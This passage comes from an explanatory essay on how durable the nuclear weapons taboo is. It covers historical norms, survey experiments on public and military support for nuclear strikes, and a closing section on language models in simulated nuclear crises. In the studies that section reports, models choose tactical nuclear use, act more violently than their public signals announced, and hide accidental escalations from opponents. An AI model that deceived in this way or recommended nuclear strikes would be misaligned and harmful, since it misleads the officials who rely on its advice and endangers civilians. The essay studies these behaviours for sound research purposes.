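In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) used this collapse to test the strength of the nuclear taboo. They reasoned that a norm resting on moral belief should hold up differently from one resting on strategic interest, and they concluded that nuclear restraint is "much more fragile than most analysts understand". The history supports their conclusion. Once each side believed that the other had broken the rule, self-interest no longer favoured restraint, and moral disapproval wasn't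 enough to hold governments back.

But the norm later recovered. Baker (2023), in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, traces it from 1899 to the present and finds that it nearly collapsed in both world wars. After 1945, new treaties protected civilians more clearly. Baker finds that the norm was strongest when states and institutions enforced it, though the most powerful state often weakened it. Its recovery is only mildly reassuring, because bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of people by then.

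The comparison is weak in two ways. Conventional bombing could shift from military targets to cities without crossing an obvious line, because bombers missed by miles and the factories they aimed at were surrounded by houses, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. And a country could endure years of conventional bombing and keep fighting, while a nuclear exchange could destroy it in an afternoon, so both sides would have a much stronger reason to stop after the first bomb. The comparison is stronger in another respect, because a nuclear attack would probably come in a desperate war, when leaders are least inclined to worry about precedent.

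### Chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and Iraq broke it repeatedly in the 1980s. The international response was weak. American diplomats knew Iraq was to blame but had instructions to say that Iran was partly responsible, according to Government Executive's *Why America Cares About Chemical Weapons* (2017). Even so, Fitzpatrick finds that Iraq's attacks didn't legitimise chemical weapons or start a rush to acquire them. In 1993 states agreed on a treaty that also bans possessing them.

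Syria's government then killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the treaty and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Yet it used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine many times. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017, and in 2018 it attacked chemical weapons sites together with Britain and France.

By Sauer's test, Syria broke the norm without eroding it. Syria and its ally Russia denied the attacks instead of defending them, which suggests that they still expected condemnation. But the norm gave people in Syria's rebel towns little protection. If a nuclear taboo survived in the same way, through several attacks that everyone condemned, it would have failed at its main purpose.

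States also give up less by renouncing chemical weapons than nuclear ones. Soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, and conventional weapons usually do the job better, so few governments were tempted to copy Syria. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, and nine states already have them. The chemical case is some evidence that a taboo can survive violations, but recovery would probably be harder after a nuclear attack that worked.

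### Erosion without use

The taboo could also weaken before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. MacDonald argues that nuclear threats, though they don't violate the taboo, "eat away at its foundation" because they suggest that a leader might consider nuclear use in less than desperate circumstances. Tannenwald told the Johns Hopkins workshop that such threats could trap leaders into carrying them out.

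Talk of more usable weapons is another concern. Some of their supporters say low-yield warheads are more ethical because they would kill fewer civilians. This sets the moral argument for sparing civilians against the one for never using nuclear weapons. In IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, Goddard and Larkin explain that scholars once tended to think a norm either holds or doesn't, but now study how disputes like this change it.

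New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, had capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 for each country, the United States and Russia, and provided for inspections, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, explains that arms control had been one of the most visible ways of managing nuclear danger since the 1960s, and that managing it now depends more on informal norms.

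New START's expiry probably matters less to the taboo than the threats do. The treaty never restricted the use of nuclear weapons and didn't cover tactical ones, and the taboo had taken hold before the superpowers limited their arsenals. The main danger is indirect, because with less information about each other's forces, both governments may plan for the worst.

There are also signs that the taboo is resilient. World Politics Review published an article titled *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo*, and the G20's condemnation of nuclear threats in 2022 is consistent with that view. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that the share of Americans who think nuclear use would violate international law has stayed at 83 per cent since 2017. Woolf suggested in July 2026 that nuclear-armed states begin by reissuing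 their old statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. Trump, Putin and Xi did so in their joint declaration that November.

Sauer's test also applies here. Most Russian officials who make nuclear threats also insist that Russia would fire only under the conditions in its doctrine, so they still accept that nuclear use needs a special justification. Karaganov, who argues openly for a strike, challenges the restraint more directly. If governments began to talk as he does, that would be stronger evidence that the restraint was eroding than another vague warning.

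### Can an exception stay an exception?

Suppose a nuclear strike really would save more people than it killed. Opponents can still object that other states would copy it with less justification. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much good the strike does and how many later attacks it causes. If it saves *S* lives on balance and leads to *n* additional attacks that each kill *D* people, it is worth it only if

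*n* < *S* ÷ *D*.

If each later attack would kill 100,000 people, a battlefield strike that saves 18,000 lives fails this test if every five such strikes lead to one additional attack. A strike that saves two million people from extermination passes unless it leads to at least twenty. On these illustrative numbers, concern about precedent is a strong objection to using nuclear weapons for a modest military gain and a much weaker one to using them to stop a genocide.

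A good justification for using nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent damage to the restraint, and may make it worse. Fitzpatrick expects a nuclear strike to cause less revulsion if the state that launches it is defending its existence, which would strengthen the case for other countries to rely on nuclear weapons. Using them for conquest would probably do less to make them acceptable.

The best reply is that many rules with exceptions remain stable. The ban on killing, for example, has an exception for self-defence. The Geneva Protocol is a closer example. Many of the states that joined it reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, yet the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas against each other.

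The exception that allowed gas in retaliation for gas worked partly because soldiers could usually tell whether the enemy had used it. An exception for retaliating against a nuclear attack is similarly clear, and most versions of the taboo already allow it. An exception for national survival is much harder to police, because the threatened government decides how grave the danger is. An exception for small strikes on remote targets has no natural limit on size, distance or number. The risk that other states would copy the use is therefore a serious objection to limited strikes, a moderate one to strikes for survival and a fairly weak one to retaliation, if the retaliation is meant to stop further attacks.

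## What experiments show about public and elite support for nuclear use

The damage one nuclear attack would do to the taboo depends partly on how firmly people hold it now. Political scientists have studied how strong the taboo is for more than a decade, using survey experiments in which people read about an imaginary crisis and choose what their government should do.

The researcher writes several versions of a mock news story that differ in a single fact, such as the number of soldiers at risk, and randomly gives each participant one. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and temperament. If one group supports a nuclear strike much more than another, the fact that differed is the likely cause. The groups have to be fairly large, because even with 200 people in each, chance alone will occasionally produce a gap of ten percentage points.

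### A laboratory in Syria

*Atomic Aversion*, by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, started this line of research in 2013. In its experiment, Americans read that Al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and that the president could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on which version of the story participants read.

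When both strikes were equally likely to work, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to just over half when it had a 45 per cent chance. People who thought nuclear use unthinkable would not have changed their minds because of the odds of success. The researchers concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military usefulness.

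"Weak" may slightly understate the participants' aversion to using nuclear weapons. In the last version, nearly half of them chose a conventional strike that would probably fail over a nuclear strike that would probably succeed, although failure might leave terrorists with a nuclear bomb. But those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that might later lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Their reasoning fits Schelling's convention or Sagan's tradition of prudence better than Tannenwald's taboo.

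### Hiroshima in the polls

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, but by 2015 only 46 per cent thought they had been "the right thing to do", according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

Pollsters have also asked a more detailed question, about what Truman should have done. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, gives the answers:

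| What Truman should have done | November 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop both bombs on cities, as he did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly use many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrate a bomb over an unpopulated area first | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Use no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

In 2015, only about 31 per cent chose to bomb cities without a demonstration, compared with 46 per cent who endorsed the bombings in the simpler poll. Some people apparently endorse the bombings because nobody has offered them another way to end the war.

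Even the detailed question is about a war fought long ago against a country that is now an ally. Sagan and Valentino suspected that Americans had changed their minds about Japan more than about nuclear weapons.

### Hiroshima again, in Iran

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated Truman's choice with Iran as the enemy. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the story participants read in July 2015. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor, although the story doesn't include this comparison. The United States destroys Iran's air force and nuclear facilities and invades, but the invasion stalls after 10,000 American deaths. The president can push on to Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the government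 into surrendering.

Of those offered a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 per cent preferred it to continuing the invasion. The share was 55.6 per cent among those offered a nuclear attack with the same death toll, and 47.7 per cent among those offered a nuclear attack that would kill two million.

Because the first two attacks kill the same number of people, the gap of about 11 points between them measures how much people mind the weapon itself. Raising the death toll twentyfold reduced support by only another 8 points. When Sagan and Valentino asked whether participants would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway, about 59 per cent approved of each nuclear attack, so some people who would not have chosen to kill two million civilians were prepared to back a president who did.

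In another version, participants could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, as a spiritual figure without political power. According to Preble, 41.1 per cent took the deal, but 40.3 per cent preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. The wish to save soldiers can't explain the second group's choice, because the deal would also have saved the soldiers.

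A desire for retribution better explains support for the hypothetical nuclear strike on Iran. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour the strike, and a large majority of those who favoured it held ordinary Iranians partly responsible for the war because they had not overthrown their government. This reasoning conflicts with just war theory, because living under a government that starts a war doesn't make a person a legitimate military target.

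### Fourteen versions of the same war

In most of its wars since Vietnam, the United States has lost far fewer than 20,000 soldiers. Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, therefore varied the number of American deaths. In September and October 2024 they gave a similar Iran story to 2,957 American adults, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. In every version, the United States was going to win the war. Continuing to fight would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans. In one further version, the number of deaths was unstated and continuing would also cause political tension at home. In each version, half the participants could choose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half could choose one that would kill two million. In nearly all the versions that stated the number of American deaths, the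 strike would reduce it to zero.

When the story didn't mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent of participants preferred a nuclear strike in the version with the smaller strike, and 14.8 per cent did in the version with the larger one. When it mentioned 40,000 American deaths, the figures were 50 and 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers, which in the larger-strike version meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

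To test how people value lives, the researchers added two versions in which the strike reduced American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Fewer people supported this strike than one that reduced deaths from 8,000 to zero, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. This fits prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, which predicts that each additional death matters less to people as the total grows. The same tendency may explain why the difference between 100,000 and two million civilian deaths had so little effect when few soldiers were at risk.

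Overall, participants chose to continue the ground war about 70 per cent of the time, and no version had a majority for a nuclear strike. Support was lower than in 2015, but that may not mean opinion has shifted, because Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers from an online platform, while Sagan and Valentino used a sample chosen to represent the public.

### The comparison effect

Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had identified two possible targets in the city. A strike on the first would kill 100,000 people, and a strike on the second would kill two million. Everyone now had the same three choices: a strike on the first target, a strike on the second, or the ground war.

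| | First shown the 100,000-death strike | First shown the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Support when only that strike was available | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Support for the smaller strike when both were available | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Support for the larger strike when both were available | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Total support when both were available | 32.2% | 40.0% |

In the group that had first seen the larger strike, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues explain the switch by what psychologists call evaluability. Most people have no feeling for how bad 100,000 deaths are compared with two million, because both numbers are enormous, but the smaller number looks merciful when they see the two together.

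Part of the increase needs no psychological explanation, because a person can consistently refuse to kill two million civilians to save 20,000 soldiers but agree to kill 100,000 civilians. In the other group, 31.6 per cent accepted the smaller strike before they had heard of the larger one, so consistent preferences would take total support from 27.6 per cent to about 32. Support rose to 40 per cent, and the remaining 8 points are the best measure of the comparison effect.

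The effect didn't work in reverse. People who saw the smaller strike first were hardly more willing to use nuclear weapons after they saw the larger one, and 36 of them switched to the ground war. One of them wrote that soldiers know what they signed up for, while civilians have had no such choice. Support for a small strike therefore depends less on whether a larger strike is also an option than on whether people have already been thinking about the larger one.

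This bears on the dispute over limited nuclear options, because military planners usually present a president with a list of strikes of different sizes. A president who has just rejected a massive attack could find a small one more acceptable than if it had been the only nuclear option offered, though Colby may be right that having more options doesn't oblige a president to use any. Daniel Post, who co-wrote the study, used to train the officers at US Strategic Command who advise on nuclear strikes. He and his co-authors want every such list to include genuine non-nuclear options, and rules that guarantee time for dissent.

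### Punishment, party and sex

The researchers also asked eight questions about punishment and related attitudes, including whether participants supported the death penalty, believed in Hell and thought that some people deserve to suffer. Participants who gave at least five punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who gave one or none. Even when only 100 American lives were at stake, more than 40 per cent of the most punitive group chose the strike.

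Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5 against 20.6 per cent), but among the most punitive members of both parties, support was nearly equal (46.9 against 46.7 per cent). Slovic and colleagues conclude that punitiveness drives support for nuclear use more than party does. The link between punitiveness and support is strong, but the study can't cleanly separate punitiveness from politics, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion. The punitiveness score includes views on gun ownership, abortion and closing the southern border, which are close to being tests of party membership, and only 2 per cent of Republicans scored low on it.

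Women supported the strikes more often than men in all ten versions that said how many Americans would die without a strike and in which the strike would prevent all those deaths. When the story left the number out, men were more supportive. The researchers think women cared more about protecting the troops. Women who supported a strike were also more likely than men who did to say they preferred it only slightly.

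About 70 per cent of participants who stuck with the ground war described their choice as virtuous, as did about 65 per cent of those who supported a strike. A taboo should make people who break it feel that they are doing something wrong, even if they think it necessary, but few of those who supported the strike seem to have felt that.

### Evidence of a firmer aversion

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery thought the Iran experiment had forced people into an answer, so they repeated it with changes in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). According to UMass Amherst, when participants could say in their own words what the United States should do, most rejected both the invasion and the attack on the city. They suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets, and many could not believe that their country would consider attacking a city full of civilians.

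More than 80 per cent also agreed that civilians should never be the target of an attack. Those who agreed, and those who knew about the Geneva Conventions, were less likely to approve of the strike. Asking participants to think about law and ethics before asking them about the strike lowered their support for it.

Carpenter's Human Security Lab found a similar majority in a 2024 survey of 1,500 Americans, half of them serving soldiers or veterans. UMass Amherst reports that 83 per cent of each half said it should never be legally permissible to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. This is strong evidence of opposition to destroying cities, but much weaker evidence of opposition to striking a fleet or an army in the desert, the cases that divided the International Court of Justice.

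Information can also reduce support for nuclear use. Schwartz (2024) lists experiments in which researchers lowered support by vividly describing what a nuclear attack does to civilians, mentioning environmental damage, or reporting that experts and politicians opposed the strike. Support did not fall close to zero in any of these experiments.

### Why the surveys disagree

Both groups of researchers are studying the same public, and they get different results mainly because they ask different questions:

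| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should another nuclear strike on a populated area ever be lawful? | 83% no |
| Should civilians ever be the object of an attack? | More than 80% no |
| Lose 20,000 soldiers, or kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon? | 55.6% nuclear weapon |
| The same question, with a peace deal as a third choice | 40.3% nuclear weapon |
| What should the United States do? (no list of choices) | Most rejected both the invasion and the strike |

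People can say that bombing cities should be illegal without having to accept any soldiers' deaths. In the Iran story, keeping to that principle does mean accepting soldiers' deaths, but the story also removes most of the reasons for keeping to it, since Iran can't retaliate, the war doesn't spread, and the strike works as promised. The only ways the story offers to end the war are winning it or bombing Mashhad.

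Sagan and Valentino's method is better for testing whether Americans reject nuclear use in all circumstances, and its results show fairly conclusively that most don't. Carpenter and Montgomery's open question is more useful for predicting what people would urge a president to do, because real governments nearly always have other choices.

Many Americans seem to accept a rule against using nuclear weapons but make exceptions similar to those made by governments and philosophers. *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, describes a poll in which 72 per cent would support nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and 54 per cent for a chemical or biological one. For attacks on a NATO ally, support fell to 44 and 31 per cent.

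Surveys can also change the opinions they measure. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) found that people who had just answered the Iran question were more likely to think bombing civilians is legal. Reading that earlier surveys had found majority support for war crimes could make participants more supportive.

A later experiment by Sagan and Valentino tested which arguments might hold up in a real debate. They gave participants arguments for and against nuclear use together, because people would hear both in a crisis. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, most arguments had little effect once the other side had replied. The main exception was the warning that other states might follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which still reduced support after a rebuttal. Legal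 and moral arguments did much less. Reminding people of the law may therefore be effective in a survey that includes no counterarguments, but much less so when a president argues publicly that the law must give way.

### Other countries

Most of this research is American, but Schwartz reports that experiments in Britain, France and Israel largely found the same willingness to accept nuclear strikes that save soldiers or bring a military advantage.

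People are more cautious when the enemy could retaliate. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO over the Baltic states. Lauren Sukin found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. These results are weak evidence for a taboo because they could reflect fear as easily as moral conviction, but they do suggest public reluctance to use nuclear weapons in the wars that would do the most damage.

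Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India to test whether people's views of a nuclear attack depend on who carries it out. Participants supported an attack by an ally or partner at least as much as one by their own government, and thought it at least as moral. They were less supportive of nuclear attacks by other countries, but this was also true of conventional attacks. Lawfare puts support at between 37 and 54 per cent, in scenarios where the target had no nuclear weapons.

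Fear of world opinion restrained American officials in the 1950s. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* quotes General Ridgway's warning that nuclear use might leave the United States "friendless and isolated in a hostile world". Schwartz's results suggest that friendly publics might be more forgiving than Ridgway expected. But he tested only two countries, both nuclear-armed, and people in Germany or Japan might react very differently.

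### Officials and soldiers

Members of the public don't order nuclear strikes, so the views of officials and officers matter more. Their views are harder to study, because few senior officials will answer a questionnaire about when they would use nuclear weapons.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified war games played by officers, diplomats and other officials. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. This is stronger evidence of reluctance than most surveys of the public have produced, and it comes from people much closer to the real decision.

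This difference doesn't prove that officials have firmer principles than voters, because the format may account for much of it. Pauly's players argued in teams, often for days, and could choose almost any policy, while survey participants decide alone, in minutes, between two or three options. Carpenter and Montgomery's participants also turned away from nuclear use when they could choose freely. Pauly's games are also more than fifty years old, and later American leaders could still conclude that they should use nuclear weapons, as cabinet-level officials did when they chose to strike Belarus in the Baltic war game.

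The Human Security Lab surveyed 750 American troops and veterans in June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iran. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 32 per cent thought the president alone should be able to order a nuclear launch, and that support for this fell by 10 points during the crisis. Another 47 per cent would allow nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21 per cent would never allow it.

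44 per cent of respondents said they would comply with an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, and 42 per cent said they would refuse. Some of the rest said it would depend on circumstances such as whether the enemy had used a nuclear weapon first.

Those refusals are not a reliable safeguard against a launch. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) reports that 47 per cent of the military participants in the lab's 2024 survey were 65 or older. The officers who would receive the order are mostly young, and the armed forces select and drill them to carry it out. They also might not know that the target was a city.

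### Would public opinion bind a leader?

Sagan and Valentino think public opinion is unlikely to constrain a president who is considering nuclear use in a major war. The timing supports this view, because a president can order a strike before voters know that anyone is considering it. The public can then only react afterwards, when many people rally to the government. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the decision was the president's than if it was their own.

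Leaders can still hold back because they expect a bad public reaction, as Eisenhower and perhaps Nixon did, but that expectation may be wrong. A president who had read the Iran experiments would have less reason to worry than Eisenhower had. Publishing the research could therefore weaken this restraint, although hiding the results would leave everyone else with a false sense of security.

The experiments probably overstate how long approval would last. Participants read a sentence about 100,000 deaths, but after a real attack people would see pictures of burned children on their phones within hours, and such vivid information lowers support. They might also learn that the war had not ended. A president who ordered an attack expecting 59 per cent approval could lose much of it within a week, too late to prevent the deaths.

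Public opinion doesn't push leaders towards nuclear use either. In the experiment on Sagan's commitment trap, voters didn't punish a president who made a vague nuclear threat and then answered a chemical attack with conventional weapons. In most of the Iran surveys, large numbers of Americans preferred to keep fighting without nuclear weapons, even if thousands of soldiers would die. A president would find plenty of public support for avoiding a nuclear strike, and probably enough for launching one.

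## How AI models treat nuclear use in simulated crises

Researchers have also put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in simulated nuclear crises. Armed forces are bringing these models into intelligence analysis and planning. No government proposes to let a model decide on a launch, but one could influence which options a leader sees and how dangerous each looks.

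Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could contribute to a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding them with information. The comparison effect in the Iran surveys suggests one way this could happen, since a model could make a small strike more acceptable by listing it beside a very large one, without recommending either.

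### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, several of them from 2026:

| State | Most recent commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
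| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" |
| China | November 2025: humans take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons systems |
| United Kingdom | 2024: human control of all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use |
| France | 2022, noted again in 2026: human control of all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use |
| India | February 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
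| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |
| North Korea, Israel | None |

The American statement matters mainly because it shows continuity, with the Trump administration keeping a promise the Biden administration made in 2022. India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made a plain public commitment.

These promises rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own authority, but they barely cover advice from AI. A president who reads an AI system's summary of a crisis and then orders a strike is still the one making the decision. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) criticizes the lack of agreement among states on what "human control" means, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

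### Payne's tournament

Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five models they tested in war games escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with 329 turns in all.

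In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions were adapted from Kahn's ladder and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead in territory became large enough.

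Payne could measure bluffing because the simulation separated signals from actions. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it acted more violently than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. The models differed in how far they went:

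| Share of each model's games that reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure counts every action at or above a tactical strike on Payne's scale, including two higher actions that are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the figure as threats. The paper reports that both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games, but it gives the same percentage for tactical use.

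Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not impede escalation. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools with advantages and drawbacks. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, because even when it chose nuclear strikes, it tried to keep them away from population centres. This restraint is closer to the just war rule of discrimination than to a taboo, which would also forbid nuclear strikes on troops.

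Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. They de-escalated after only 4 of 28 actions at the level of tactical use or above. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Conceding would have meant giving up territory, which decided the game, so this result is less alarming than it looks.

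### Deadlines and accidents

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it was behind on the last turn and chose a tactical nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

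Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they read that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. A model that used nuclear weapons after reading this was accepting an argument from national survival that was already in the prompt.

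Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

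GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one case it had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The games show that a model can plan a limited strike carefully without allowing for the chance that it won't stay limited. They can't show how often a real limited strike would get out of control, because Payne made up the accident rate.

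### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Later in 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger test with very different results. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

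In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of a model's answers, and almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

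Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the taboo. It is also consistent with ordinary prudence, since a model could avoid nuclear use because a threat seemed enough. They worry more about threats of nuclear war, which may come to look more normal if officials consult systems that readily suggest them.

The models often gave different answers when a prompt was repeated. All five repeat runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

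In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference could be bias, but it could also reflect what the models had learned about each country's policy. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use pledge.

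Adding pressure to the prompt had less effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for only three models, by 4 percentage points each for GPT and GLM and 8 for DeepSeek. A bare statement that survival was at stake therefore had much less effect here than Payne's detailed stories appear to have had.

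### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Rian Touchent, a researcher in Paris, tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's advice on nuclear use. Touchent gave nine models the same scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, are competing for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, and the model advises Alpha in the tenth and last. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to "WIN", a launch wins at once and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians.

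Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each version 30 times. These are some of the launch rates:

| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
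| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also launched less often in Japanese. Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, like GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

A further test suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the prompt. When Sonnet was winning and had an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. When both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, it launched in 7 per cent. But the instruction itself also had a strong effect. Without it, Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of runs in English, even though it was already reasoning in English.

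The Japanese answers often included moral objections that were not in the prompt. In one, the model declined to launch because there was "no reason to pay the moral cost". Touchent attributes this to the focus on victims in Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, and to the language's family of words for people and things the bombs irradiated.

This guess is plausible, but the results in other languages are evidence against it. French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning, and French and Portuguese had most of the effect that Japanese had on Opus when Alpha was losing. The Japanese word for "Hiroshima" appeared only once in 8,646 records of the models' reasoning. Some of the effect may come simply from using a language other than English. Claude translated the prompts, so small differences in wording could also have contributed, although Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the effect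 too.

### Why the rates differ so much

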